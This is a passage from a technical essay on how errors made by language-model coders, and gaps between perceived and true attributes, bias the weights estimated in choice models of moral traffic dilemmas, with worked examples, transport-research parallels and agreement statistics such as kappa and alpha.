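U(0) is how well things go if nobody switches, U(n) is how well they go if all *n* interested people do, and τ and β are constants. The cognitive model's mean error was 0.06 with people's estimates of these outcomes and 0.13 with GPT-4's estimates. GPT-4 had an error of 0.44 when it judged directly. Both versions of the cognitive model got every yes-or-no verdict right, while GPT-4 alone got half. Kwon and colleagues call GPT-4 on its own "completely unresponsive" to the relevant features, which seems too strong, since its answers correlated at 0.66 with people's judgments.

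### When an accurate coder predicts worse

GPT-4's estimates of the outcomes on the lake matched the experimenters' figures exactly. People's estimates fell as the number of anglers approached the point where the fish would die out, although nothing was supposed to go wrong until the number passed it. In the Hank scenarios, GPT-4's estimates of repair costs followed the true costs closely, while people often guessed too high. Kwon and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was, in a sense, too accurate. The cognitive models describe how people get from their own estimates to a judgment, so using correct estimates in place of people's leads to wrong predictions of their judgments.

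As an invented example, suppose the fish die out if more than six people switch, and exactly six want to. Suppose also that τ is 4, β is −2, and the loss of all the fish counts as 1. A factual coder reports no loss, and the model predicts that 88% of people will accept the switch. If people feel that six is uncomfortably close to the limit and put the loss at 0.3, the prediction falls to 69%. Changing β to fit the six-angler case would make the predictions worse for two or three anglers, where nobody was worried.

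Not every misperception does this. If everyone overestimates repair costs by 50%, an analyst who fits β to the judgments using the true costs will get a β 50% larger than with the perceived costs, and exactly the same predictions. But anyone who interprets β as how much people mind property damage will overestimate it.

The explanation is fairly convincing for the lake, because GPT-4's figures were correct and still predicted worse. It is much less convincing for the 148 scenarios. Most of their features, such as whether the art class would be distracted, have no true value to compare with, so ordinary coding mistakes could account for the difference. People's estimates for the lake may also not be mistakes, since someone who expects a seventh angler to turn up has good reason to worry when there are six.

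The coder was gpt-4-0314, a now very old version from March 2023, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with a newer one. The closest later study, by Morlat and colleagues, didn't compare the model's codings with what participants believed, so it can't show whether a newer model would change the result. A newer model would presumably make fewer factual mistakes. But gpt-4-0314 made none on the lake, so a better model given the same questions would predict people's judgments there no better.

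Images could be different, because a model coding them can still get many of the facts wrong. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (a 2025 benchmark paper) tested several small models on simple questions about traffic scenes. The best model averaged about 60% correct, compared with about 85% for a small group of people. Larger and newer models should do better, but a weak vision model could miss both the facts and what viewers saw.

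### Perceived minutes and measured minutes

Moral studies have rarely measured what people believed about each attribute. Transport researchers have argued for decades about whether to use facts or perceptions, because travellers' beliefs about how long a trip takes differ a lot from the measured time.

Choices alone can't resolve the argument. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, describes a standard model in which drivers don't always take the quickest route. They may misjudge the travel times, or they may judge them perfectly and also care about comfort or scenery. The two accounts are mathematically equivalent. Similarly, if viewers want the car to cross the line more often than the real risk from the taxi seems to justify, they may be overestimating that risk or care about it a great deal.

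Separating facts from perceptions requires a measure of what people believed. *Mitigating the impact of errors in travel time reporting on mode choice modelling* (Varotto, Glerum and colleagues, 2017) uses travel times reported by 901 staff at the University of Trieste. Those who came by public transport reported an average trip of 31.2 minutes, 1.84 times the 17.0 minutes that software calculated. Misperception doesn't explain the whole gap, because the software counted only time on board, while passengers may have included the walk to the stop and the wait.

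The researchers then estimated perception and valuation together:

perceived time = 22.4 + 0.587 × calculated time + noise

utility of public transport = … − 0.178 × perceived time

An extra calculated minute adds 0.587 of a perceived minute, and each perceived minute lowers utility by 0.178. Multiplying the two gives −0.104 per calculated minute, close to the −0.109 from an ordinary logit that used the calculated times directly. The ordinary logit's coefficient combines how people perceive time with how they value it, and that model can't separate the two.

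This split assumes that reported times are centred on perceived times, once the model allows for habits such as reading on the bus. *Over-reporting vs. overreacting* (Peer, Knockaert and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason to doubt this. Commuters in the study overstated their driving times by a factor of 1.5, but the researchers found no robust evidence, in either real or hypothetical choices of when to travel, that drivers acted as if they misperceived the times to that extent. A commuter who reports 45 minutes may therefore still plan for 30. However, Varotto and colleagues cite a study of route choice in which reported times explained the choices better than GPS times did.

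Reported travel times can also be used to estimate the true time. Whereas the Trieste study treated them as evidence of a belief, *Quantifying errors in travel time and cost by latent variables* (Lorenzo Varela, Börjesson and Daly, 2018) treated the reported and calculated times of 3,777 Stockholm commuters as two noisy measurements of one true time. For car trips, the reported times were less accurate than those calculated by software. Allowing for errors in both time and cost lowered the estimated value of an hour's driving from 155 to 87 kronor. The data alone don't determine whether a researcher should treat a reported time as a belief or as a measurement of the true time.

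### Finding out what people believed

The obvious way to code a moral attribute is to ask the people who made the choices how much harm they expected from each option, but their answers will depend on the question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed people pictures of clothes, meals and dogs, and comments from an online forum. Some participants said only whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content in a meal. Others read a rule banning those features, judged whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their judgment. For 11 of the 12 features, participants asked only about the facts reported the feature more often than those who judged violations. For meals and dogs, applying the rule mechanically to the factual answers gave violation rates 15 to 20 percentage points higher than when participants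 judged violations themselves.

Telling the factual group what the judgment was for didn't remove the difference. Part of the difference could come from the format, since someone who has just approved a meal has little reason to tick "high sugar" afterwards. Whatever the cause, the difference matters for the legality attribute. Viewers might say, if asked, that the car crossed a solid line, but they may not have thought of it as breaking the law when they decided what the car should do. A codebook that codes every crossed line as a violation would then overstate how often viewers thought the car was breaking the law.

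Letting people describe the scene in their own words avoids prompting them with the codebook's categories. Glerum, Atasoy and Bierlaire (2013), in *Using semi-open questions to integrate perceptions in choice models*, did this for the comfort of public transport. They turned adjectives written by 1,763 people in Switzerland into indicators of perceived comfort and used these in a model of how people travelled. A language model could code such descriptions on a larger scale. Each viewer would write a sentence or two about what might happen if the car braked, and the model would code that text instead of the footage.

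Asking the coder model how dangerous the scene would look to an ordinary viewer is cheaper, but there is reason to doubt its answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it answer new ones as that person would. Across 19 studies, the average correlation with the real person's answers was only 0.20, and one of the five distortions they describe is "hyper-rationality". These studies covered many kinds of attitudes and decisions but not estimates of harm, so they are indirect evidence.

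Words for probability raise a related problem in written scenarios. If a story says only that the taxi is "unlikely" to stop in time, it gives no actual probability to record, so what matters is how readers interpret the word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that the numbers language models assign to such words differ systematically from people's and are mostly too high. Asking the models to explain their answers made each model more consistent but did not correct the bias. A team could ask a few dozen readers what probability each word means to them and put those numbers in the codebook.

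### Which target should guide a vehicle?

A safety system shouldn't reproduce people's mistakes. If viewers overlook the taxi because it is behind them, the vehicle should still account for it. This seems to be a reason to code the facts both when estimating the weights and when the vehicle is driving.

But coding the facts when estimating the weights builds people's mistakes into the weights. Suppose people notice only half of any difference in harm, and each step of harm they do notice has a weight of −1.0. A logit fitted to the true harm gives a weight of −0.5. In a version of the cyclist scene where braking really will cause a minor injury, the fitted weight gives braking a utility of −0.5 and crossing −0.6, so the vehicle brakes. With the weight people give to harm they notice, braking has a utility of −1.0, so the vehicle crosses. The vehicle using the fitted weight acts as if it had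 noticed only half the harm, even though it has perfect information about the taxi.

So the better approach is to estimate the weights from what people believed and then have the vehicle apply them to its best estimate of the facts. Its choices would approximate what people would want if they saw the situation correctly. If a researcher only wants to predict how people will react to a scene, beliefs are the right input at both stages.

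This takes more work, since every scene used for estimation needs two codings, and it is only as good as the measure of belief. It also assumes that any gap between people's estimates and the facts is a mistake. Viewers who rate a close pass as very dangerous, when it rarely ends in a collision, may have misjudged the odds. They may also think that a car should not be that near a cyclist, and be using the harm scale to say so. If the vehicle corrects that as a misperception, it ignores part of what they value. A follow-up question that gives viewers the actual risk and asks them to choose again would help to tell the two apart. Those who had misjudged the odds should tend to change their answer, and those who object to the close pass itself should not.

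## What does coding error do to the estimated weights?

Whichever target a researcher chooses for an attribute, some coded values will miss it. Even random errors that average zero make the attribute's own weight too small, and they distort the weights of other attributes that the coder got exactly right. Errors that follow a pattern can inflate a weight or reverse its sign. More data would make the weights more precise but would not remove these biases.

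Most of the theory is about linear regression, as are most of the recent papers on machine-coded variables that *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) reviews. Tests on choice models come from transport research and economics. No study of moral choice appears to have measured how much coding error changed its estimated weights, so the moral examples here use invented numbers.

### One noisy attribute

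The mildest case is classical error, which averages zero and is unrelated to the true attributes and to the choice. Suppose people rate how acceptable many manoeuvres are, and a researcher regresses the ratings on coded harm. Coded harm is W = X + u, where X is the true harm and u is the error. Each unit of true harm changes the rating by β.

The manoeuvres with the highest codes got there partly by being harmful and partly because an error pushed them up. Their true harm is therefore lower on average than their codes. For the same reason, the manoeuvres with the lowest codes are more harmful than they look. The ratings of the two groups differ less than the gap in codes would suggest, so the slope comes out too flat. In a large sample, the naive estimate, which treats the codes as if they were true, settles at

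naive weight = λβ, where λ = Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(u)]

Here λ is the reliability of the codes, the share of their variance that comes from true values. If true harm has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, λ is 0.8 and the estimated weight is a fifth smaller than the true weight, β. Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". Coding more manoeuvres would make the estimate more precise, but it would still settle around 0.8β.

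Harm scores have no natural unit, so researchers often rescale them to have a standard deviation of 1. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2026) shows that the weight is then multiplied by √λ (0.89 in this example) instead of λ. Random error increases the standard deviation of the codes, and dividing by this larger standard deviation offsets part of the shrinkage.

### How the error spreads to a second attribute

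Suppose the model also includes law-breaking, which the coder records without error. Harm and law-breaking each have a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.5 because illegal manoeuvres tend to be more dangerous. The harm codes again contain classical error with a variance of 0.25. The true weights, without their minus signs, are 1 for harm and 0.5 for law-breaking.

The regression can't use the true harm X₁. It has the harm code W₁ and the true law-breaking X₂, and the best linear guess of X₁ from these two (with all averages set to zero) is

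λ₁W₁ + (1 − λ₁)ρX₂, where λ₁ = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + Var(u))

and ρ is the correlation between the two attributes. With these numbers, λ₁ = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75. Putting the guess in place of X₁ gives the naive weights:

- harm: 0.75 × 1 = 0.75
- law-breaking: 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.625

The estimated weight on harm shrinks more than it did when harm was the only feature. Some of harm's true variation overlaps with law-breaking and only the rest can identify harm's weight, while the noise stays the same size. The weight on law-breaking rises because law-breaking helps to predict the harm that the coder missed, so its weight includes some of harm's effect. The ratio of harm's weight to law-breaking's weight falls from 2 to 1.2.

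A change like that can alter what a vehicle does. Suppose braking would cause one more unit of harm than crossing the line, and crossing would involve 1.5 more units of law-breaking than braking. With the true weights, the penalty is 1 for braking and 0.75 for crossing, so the vehicle crosses. With the naive weights, the penalties are 0.75 and 0.94, so it brakes.

The direction of the spillover depends on which scenes the researcher collected. In scenes that pose a dilemma, the safer manoeuvre is often the illegal one, so harm and law-breaking correlate negatively. At a correlation of −0.5, the naive weights would be 0.75 and 0.375. Each is a quarter too small, and their ratio happens to stay at 2. Two teams using the same coder and the same kind of participants could reach different conclusions about how much people care about the law, just because one looked for dilemmas and the other took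 ordinary traffic.

Spillover can also give weight to a feature that has no effect. In the original example, law-breaking would get a naive weight of 0.125 even if people didn't care about the law at all, and with enough data that weight would be statistically significant. *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression* (Brunner and Austin, 2009) reports unacceptably high rates of such false positives in a large set of simulations.

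### Does the same hold in a choice model?

Choices are yes-or-no outcomes, so the linear formulas don't apply directly. Bhatta and Larsen (2011), in *Errors in variables in multinomial choice modeling*, show where the error enters a logit. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that satisfy, for every attribute *k*,

Σ (y − P) xₖ = 0

The estimated weights make Σ(y − P)xₖ equal zero for each attribute k. The sum runs over all options in all choices, y is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and P is the probability that the model gives to the option. If xₖ contains a random error u, the sum gains two terms, Σyu and −ΣPu. The first averages zero because the error is unrelated to what people chose. The second doesn't, because the model calculates P from the coded values, so P depends on u. The weights have to shift to bring the total back to zero. P also appears in the equations for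 all the other attributes, so their weights shift too.

The probit, a close relative of the logit in which the random term ε is normal, gives an exact answer if the attributes and errors are normal too. Let the two attributes in the example now be differences between braking and crossing. The harm code and law-breaking together leave part of the true harm unexplained, with a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. People respond to that part but the analyst can't see it, so it becomes part of ε, like any other influence the model leaves out, and raises the variance of ε from 1 to 1.1875. The probit fixes this variance at 1, which divides every weight by √1.1875, or about 1.09.

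| | Harm | Law-breaking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Naive, linear regression | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.2 |
| Naive, probit | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| Naive, logit (approximate) | 0.73 | 0.61 | about 1.2 |

Taking the ratio cancels the extra shrinkage, but it doesn't correct the first part of the problem, which had already moved the ratio from 2 to 1.2.

The logit row is approximate because adding a normal error to a Gumbel one doesn't produce another Gumbel. The logit's standard random term is also larger (the difference between two options has a variance of about 3.29), so the same unexplained harm shrinks the weights by only about 3%. But the shrinkage grows with the weight, and would be about 20% if harm had a true weight of 3. The assumption that attributes are normally distributed is a bigger worry, because on a scale from 0 to 3 the best guess of the true value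 may not be a linear function of the code. The formulas therefore give only a rough idea of the size of the bias.

### What simulations show

Researchers measure how error affects the estimated weights by generating choices from known weights, adding error to one variable and fitting an ordinary logit. *Simple Estimation of Semiparametric Models with Measurement Errors* (Evdokimov and Zeleneev, 2016; last revised November 2026) does this mainly to test a correction, described in a later section, but it also reports how the uncorrected logit performs.

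In their first experiment, 2,000 simulated people choose among three options. A single variable, x, raises the utility of option 1. Two other variables correlate with x at 0.7 but do not affect choices, and the analyst measures both perfectly. The table shows the results, averaged over 5,000 runs, as the error in x grows. The marginal effect is the change in the probability of option 1 per unit of x, and its true value is 0.222. The last two columns show how often a test wrongly finds that the irrelevant variables affect that probability, which should happen 5% of the time.

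| Standard deviation of the error, relative to x | Reliability | Naive marginal effect | Shortfall | False positives, first variable | False positives, second variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.94 | 0.190 | 15% | 31% | 9% |
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.132 | 40% | 99% | 43% |
| 3/4 | 0.64 | 0.089 | 60% | 100% | 75% |

The middle row has the same amount of error as the worked example, a reliability of 0.80. If the other variables didn't overlap with x, this error would shrink the estimated effect by a fifth. They overlap so much that the loss is twice that. The linear formula predicts a loss of 33% with one overlapping variable and 42% with two, so it is quite accurate here.

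The false positives seem more serious for anyone studying moral trade-offs. A researcher with noisy harm codes and perfect legality codes could be almost certain to conclude that people care about legality even if nobody did. A larger sample would make this error more likely, because the spurious weight stays the same size while its standard error shrinks.

The second experiment uses real data on business travellers going between Montreal and Toronto by air, car or train. Evdokimov and Zeleneev treated the weights estimated from these data as true, simulated new choices and added error to the travellers' income. Income is a characteristic of the person, so the experiment does not test error in an attribute of the options. The true income elasticity of flying is 1.11, meaning that a 1% rise in income raises the probability of flying by about 1.11%. When the error is half as large as the true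 variation in income, the naive estimate is 0.24 too low, and a test rejects the true value 62% of the time instead of 5%. When the error is three quarters as large, the estimate is 0.43 too low and the rejection rate is 99.5%. The shortfalls are 22% and 39%, close to the 20% and 36% that reliability alone would predict, presumably because income overlaps less with the other variables.

Errors of this size are common in survey data. Validation studies cited by Evdokimov and Zeleneev imply ratios of 0.29 to 0.37 for years of education and 0.63 to 0.77 for hours worked. A language model's harm scores could be more or less accurate than these survey measures, depending on the codebook and the scenes.

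Bhatta and Larsen simulated how about 2,000 commuters in the Oslo region would choose among up to six ways of getting to work, then added noise to one attribute of the options, the time needed to get to and from public transport. Noise with 10% of the attribute's variance cut its estimated weight by 17%, and noise with 25% cut it by 32%. The one-attribute formula predicts cuts of 9% and 20%. With the larger error, the estimated weight on waiting time rose by 12% and the weight on car travel time fell by 11%, though both attributes were free of error.

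In another run, they added noise to the walking and cycling distances. The weight on walking distance fell by 30% and the weight on cycling distance by 12%. The weight on time spent aboard public transport also fell, by 27%, although they had added no noise to that attribute. An analyst who checked only the weights on the noisy attributes would miss some of the largest errors.

### Options that resemble each other

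Only the differences between options affect choices, and differences are often less reliable than the values they come from.

Suppose true harm has a variance of 1 within each option and its codes have a reliability of 0.80, so the error variance is 0.25. The two manoeuvres in a scene share a street, a speed and a cyclist, so suppose also that their true harm correlates at 0.6. The difference in true harm then has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. If the coder's errors for the two manoeuvres are independent, the difference has an error variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Its reliability is therefore 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62. A researcher who checked the codes one option at a time would expect the estimated weight to shrink by 20%, but it would shrink by 38%, even before any spillover.

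The effect of coding error on the estimated weights gets worse as the options become more alike. Everyday traffic scenes are probably a hard case, because braking a little and braking slightly harder differ only slightly in harm.

Errors that the options share do less damage. If the coder overrates the speed of the traffic and raises its harm ratings for both manoeuvres by the same amount, the mistake cancels in the difference between them. In this example, the reliability of the difference returns to 0.80 if the errors also correlate at 0.6, and rises above it if they correlate more strongly. In the Stockholm data used by Lorenzo Varela and colleagues, driving and riding as a passenger have the same calculated travel time and therefore the same error. The error cancels when those two are compared with each other, but remains when either is compared with public transport. A coder model that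 rates both manoeuvres in a single query may make a larger share of its errors on both alike than one that rates them separately. This would be worth testing.

For the errors to cancel, the attribute must also have the same weight for both options. In the Oslo simulation, walking and cycling distances had identical errors, but a kilometre on foot lowers utility about four times as much as a kilometre by bike, so most of the error remained.

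### More respondents don't help

When thousands of people judge the same scene, their responses are all analyzed with the same coded values, including any errors. If the coder gave braking a harm score of 1 when it should have been 0, the score is wrong by 1 for every respondent. Adding respondents reduces the uncertainty about what people choose in that scene but doesn't correct the score.

The number of scenes therefore limits what the data can show. In the one-attribute example with a reliability of 0.80, the naive weight would average 80% of the true weight, but the coding errors in any particular set of scenes might happen to line up with true harm or against it. Even with an unlimited number of respondents, the naive weight would usually fall between about 65% and 95% of the true weight with 30 scenes, roughly the size of the campus experiment's pool, and between about 78% and 82% with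 1,000 scenes. Standard errors that treat every answer as independent ignore this variation and could be close to zero with that many respondents. Grouping the answers by scene when calculating the standard errors makes them more realistic, but the estimated weight is still a fifth too low on average.

Averaging several codings of each scene would reduce the attenuation, provided the errors in them are independent. Two people might make independent errors, but the same model asked twice will probably repeat many of its errors.

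*An inexact science* (Donovan, de Graaff and de Groot, 2023), a study of commuting in Brisbane, is the best real parallel. The census covered 571,333 full-time workers, but recorded only the zones in which they lived and worked. The study assigned everyone who commuted between the same two zones the same travel time by car and the same time by public transport, wherever in the zone they lived. There were 49,793 pairs of zones, so the number of workers is a poor measure of how much information the data contain on travel times.

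Donovan and colleagues estimated the size of the errors by calculating travel times from 20 points in each home zone. Allowing for the errors roughly tripled the weights on car and public transport times in the model of how people travel, and raised the weight on travel time in the model of where they live and work by about a third. The errors may not explain all of the tripling. They were only about 10% of the average travel time for cars and 13% for public transport, and errors that small should attenuate the weights much less. The corrected model can adjust the travel time of each pair of zones to fit the choices there, so the adjusted times may also reflect other differences between places, such as parking.

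### Which attribute does the coder get more wrong?

An ethical goal function depends on the ratios between weights, and coding error shifts these ratios in favour of the attributes that the coder measures better. If harm and law-breaking are uncorrelated and are coded with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, a true harm-to-law-breaking ratio of 2 becomes 2 × 0.6 / 0.9, or about 1.33. Legality is often easier to code than harm because the coder can look up the rule, so uncorrected weights may well make people seem more concerned with the law and less concerned with harm than they are.

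Knowing that measurement error biases weights towards zero is not enough to predict how it changes their ratio, and transport researchers have seen ratios move in both directions. Walker, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Travel demand models in the developing world*, studied travel choices in a Chinese city with poor data on travel times. They warned that a model that ignores the error may understate the value of time, which is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost. Noise in travel times has that effect because it dilutes the weight on time. In Stockholm, Lorenzo Varela and colleagues found larger errors in cost than in time, so the naive weight on cost was more diluted. This helps to explain why correcting both errors lowered the value of an hour's driving, as the previous section reported.

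In one version of the Brisbane study's model, the naive weight on car travel time was 0.009, which would mean that drivers don't care how long the drive takes. Allowing for error changed it to −2.57. People should be less likely to drive when the car trip is longer, and more likely to when the public transport trip is longer. Because both times tend to be long for the same pairs of zones (they correlate at 0.75), error in one causes the model to attribute part of its effect to the other, which offsets the other's own effect.

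These studies mostly deal with distances and times, where the cause of the error is easy to see, while a harm score can be wrong for many more reasons. *Measurement error induced by locational uncertainty when estimating discrete choice models* (2019) randomly moved patients' home addresses in simulations of hospital choice and found that even small displacements noticeably shrank the weight on distance.

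### Yes-or-no attributes

Many moral attributes are yes-or-no, such as whether a manoeuvre breaks the law. Errors in coding these attributes can't be classical, because a true 1 can only be miscoded as 0 and a true 0 only as 1, so the error always depends on the true value.

In a linear regression with one such attribute, and errors that are otherwise unrelated to the outcome, the naive weight is

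β × [share of true cases among those coded 1 − share of true cases among those coded 0]

The bracket can be far below 1 even when the coder is accurate. Suppose 100 out of 2,000 manoeuvres are illegal, and the coder classifies 95% of the illegal ones and 95% of the legal ones correctly. It flags 95 illegal manoeuvres and 95 of the 1,900 legal ones, so only half of the flagged manoeuvres are illegal. Of the 1,810 it doesn't flag, 5 are illegal, or 0.3%. The bracket is 0.50 − 0.003, so the estimated weight is about half what it should be. If half of all manoeuvres were illegal, the same coder would reduce the weight by only 10%. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) also warns that ignoring errors in such labels can bias the results even when accuracy exceeds 90%.

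Moral studies are often about a rare attribute, so overall accuracy can be very misleading. The share of flagged cases that have the attribute is much more informative.

When an attribute has three or more levels, coding errors can inflate a weight. Suppose the true weights are −0.2 for a minor injury and −2.0 for a severe one, and one in ten injuries coded as minor is really severe. The naive weight for a minor injury is then about 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × (−2.0) = −0.38, nearly twice the true value. Yang, McFowland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* that errors in machine-coded variables can cause overestimates as well as underestimates, and that the bias can be large even when the machine predicts reasonably well.

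### Errors that follow a pattern

Systematic error is error whose average varies with the true attributes or with other features of the situation. Bhatta and Larsen discuss a simple form, W = a + bX + u, where W is the coded value, X is the true value and u is random error. If a coder model avoids the ends of the harm scale, so that a true difference of one point is coded as half a point, b is 0.5. Without random error, the estimated weight on harm then doubles, because each coded point represents two true points. In Brisbane, the calculated travel times appeared to be too short for short trips and too long for long ones. This kind of error stretches the scale and makes the estimated weight smaller.

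The constant *a* cancels if it is the same for every option. It doesn't cancel if the coder adds half a step of harm to every manoeuvre that crosses a line and to no others. A model with a separate constant for crossing can absorb the extra harm, but that constant no longer measures how people feel about crossing itself.

The pattern can also run from one attribute to another. Suppose a coder model records harm as the true harm plus 0.8 of a step for every step of law-breaking, perhaps because illegal manoeuvres seem more dangerous to it. (Whether models make errors like this because of their own values is a question for a later section.) With true weights of −1 for harm and −0.5 for law-breaking, utility is

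V = −X₁ − 0.5X₂ = −(W₁ − 0.8X₂) − 0.5X₂ = −W₁ + 0.3X₂

The weight on harm is exactly right, but the weight on law-breaking has changed sign. The data would seem to show that people *prefer* to break the law when harm is equal, and a vehicle using these weights would favor breaking it too. This example has no random coding error, so the result holds exactly for the logit, whatever the distribution of the attributes. If the coder marked harm down by 0.8 instead, the weight on law-breaking would become −1.3, more than twice its true value.

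The estimated weights can be wrong even when the coding errors average zero. The coder could overrate harm in illegal manoeuvres and underrate it in legal ones, and the weight on law-breaking would be just as wrong even if these errors cancelled over the whole sample. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for language models that simulate people's answers. There the error is in the outcome instead of an attribute, but errors that cancel overall still shift the slope if they differ between groups.

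Differential error, which is still associated with the choice once the attributes in the model are known, can produce a weight for an attribute that nobody used. Suppose people ignore harm and choose at random, with one person judging each scene. The coder model has access to their choices and adds half a step of harm to the option they rejected. If true harm has a variance of 1 in each option and is independent between them, the estimated logit weight on harm is −0.5. This result looks plausible because most readers expect people to avoid harm.

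Hiding the choices from the coder removes the most obvious cause, but a feature that affects both the coder and the people can have the same effect. For example, if a clip is dark, the coder may give crossing a higher harm score, while viewers may reject crossing because they dislike any unusual manoeuvre at night. Unless the model includes darkness, the weight on harm will include some of that dislike. This happened with Yan's negative weight on bus stops, which mostly reflected street clutter.

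Asking participants how much harm they expected has a similar risk if the question comes after the choice. Someone who has just had the car cross the line may justify the decision by describing braking as more dangerous than it seemed at the time. Asking first avoids this but draws attention to harm, which may change what people choose. A study could randomise the order and compare the estimated weights under each order.

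## How closely do model coders agree with human coders?

How much coding errors distort a weight depends on their size and on what they correlate with. Researchers usually check for these errors by having people code some of the same situations and comparing the results. In the broadest recent test, most models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This is only limited reassurance, because people often disagree and because a coder that agrees well with people can still produce a distorted weight.

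### Measuring agreement

Suppose a person and a model each decide which of 100 manoeuvres are illegal. Each flags 10, and 5 of these are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 90%. But two coders who each flagged 10 manoeuvres at random would already agree about 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders fill:

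κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 0 means the coders agree as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If each coder had flagged half the manoeuvres, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha does much the same with disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

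In the example, 20 of the 200 codes are "illegal", so two codes drawn at random differ 18.1% of the time, and α = 1 − 0.10/0.181 = 0.45. Alpha also works with more than two coders, with missing codes, and with scales where small disagreements should count less than large ones.

For scales such as harm, researchers often report the correlation between model and human scores. If a model coder halves every human score, the correlation is still perfect, but the choice model's estimated weight on harm doubles. The correlation can also be positive when the model coder ranks the options within each scene wrongly. Suppose a person scores the harm from braking and crossing as 0 and 1 in one scene, and 2 and 3 in another, while the model coder scores them 1 and 0, then 3 and 2. The correlation across the four pairs of scores is 0.6, yet the model coder got the safer manoeuvre wrong both times. A choice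 model uses only the differences between options, so researchers should correlate those differences.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) found a smaller gap of this kind in language-model scores for countries' political history. The scores for the power of French civil society had a rank correlation of 0.87 with an expert index, but the correlation was 0.40 for changes from one decade to the next.

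Error rates by true class show which mistakes a coder makes. The false negative rate is the share of illegal manoeuvres the coder misses, and the false positive rate is the share of legal ones it flags. If the person in the first example was right every time, the model missed 5 of 10 illegal manoeuvres (50%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 90 legal ones (6%).

### A better score can give a worse weight

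Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared three language models with nearly 700 human annotators at spotting five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, in tweets, news and forum posts. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the texts that expressed a concern, while people missed 52.7%. The models wrongly flagged 16.1% of the other texts, compared with 10.1% for people. The models usually ranked among the top quarter of annotators when scored by the average of their accuracy on texts that expressed a concern and their accuracy on texts that didn't.

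For care in tweets, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 78% on this measure and the average person 71%. Claude missed 7.2% of the relevant tweets and wrongly flagged 35.8% of the rest, while people missed 50.3% and wrongly flagged 6.9%. If a fifth of all tweets express care and a researcher uses the codes as a yes-or-no attribute in a linear regression, the formula in the previous section gives a naive weight of about 37% of the true one with Claude's codes and 52% with the average person's. Claude's codes would give the less accurate weight despite its higher score, because about 60% of the tweets it flags would not express care.

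These error rates depend on an estimated truth, which Skorski and Landowska inferred from the annotators' conflicting codes. They think people systematically miss moral content. An expert agreed with the models on most of a selection of disputed posts, but Skorski and Landowska had picked posts in which the models found much more moral content than people did. Some of the published codes also seem to read too much into the posts. For example, Claude found care in a post asking whether Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) cites work in which a prompt without examples produced roughly ten times as many false positives as trained coders did for some concepts.

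Even the error rates by true class can miss the most damaging pattern, in which a coder's mistakes are related to people's choices. Suppose crossing the line endangers the cyclist in 200 of 1,000 scenes. One person judges each scene, and people ignore the danger, so half of them cross in both dangerous and safe scenes. A coder finds all 200 dangerous scenes and wrongly flags 50 safe ones, which gives an accuracy of 95% and a kappa of 0.86. If the 50 mistakes fall equally on scenes where people crossed and scenes where they braked, the logit weight on danger is correctly 0. If all 50 fall on scenes where people braked, the weight is −0.54. Accuracy, kappa and both error rates are the same in the two cases.

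### Fourteen studies, coded again

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) ran the broadest comparison. They took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random for each concept. Thirteen language models released between May 2024 and April 2026 coded all the texts, as did the three researchers, who are doctoral students trained in political science. The models and researchers used the same codebooks, and the researchers didn't discuss difficult cases.

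The three people agreed very well on some concepts and not at all on others, as these five examples show.

| Concept | Raw agreement among the three people | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.73 |
| Moral rhetoric | 84.7% | 0.46 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.02 |

Raw agreement is higher for commercial issues than for fiscal policy, but alpha is half as high because few of the texts mention commercial issues. When a concept is rare and there are 100 texts, changing a single code can change alpha a lot.

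In the seven studies where human coders agreed most with each other, their average alpha was 0.61. Excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model, the other twelve models had average alphas with the human coders of 0.47 to 0.64. In the remaining seven studies, the human coders' average alpha with each other was 0.28, and the same twelve models' average alphas with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

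Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who coded 20 texts each. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were the texts on which the models agreed least. The crowd workers matched the three researchers' codes about 65% of the time, and their alpha with the researchers was 0.13 lower than the models'.

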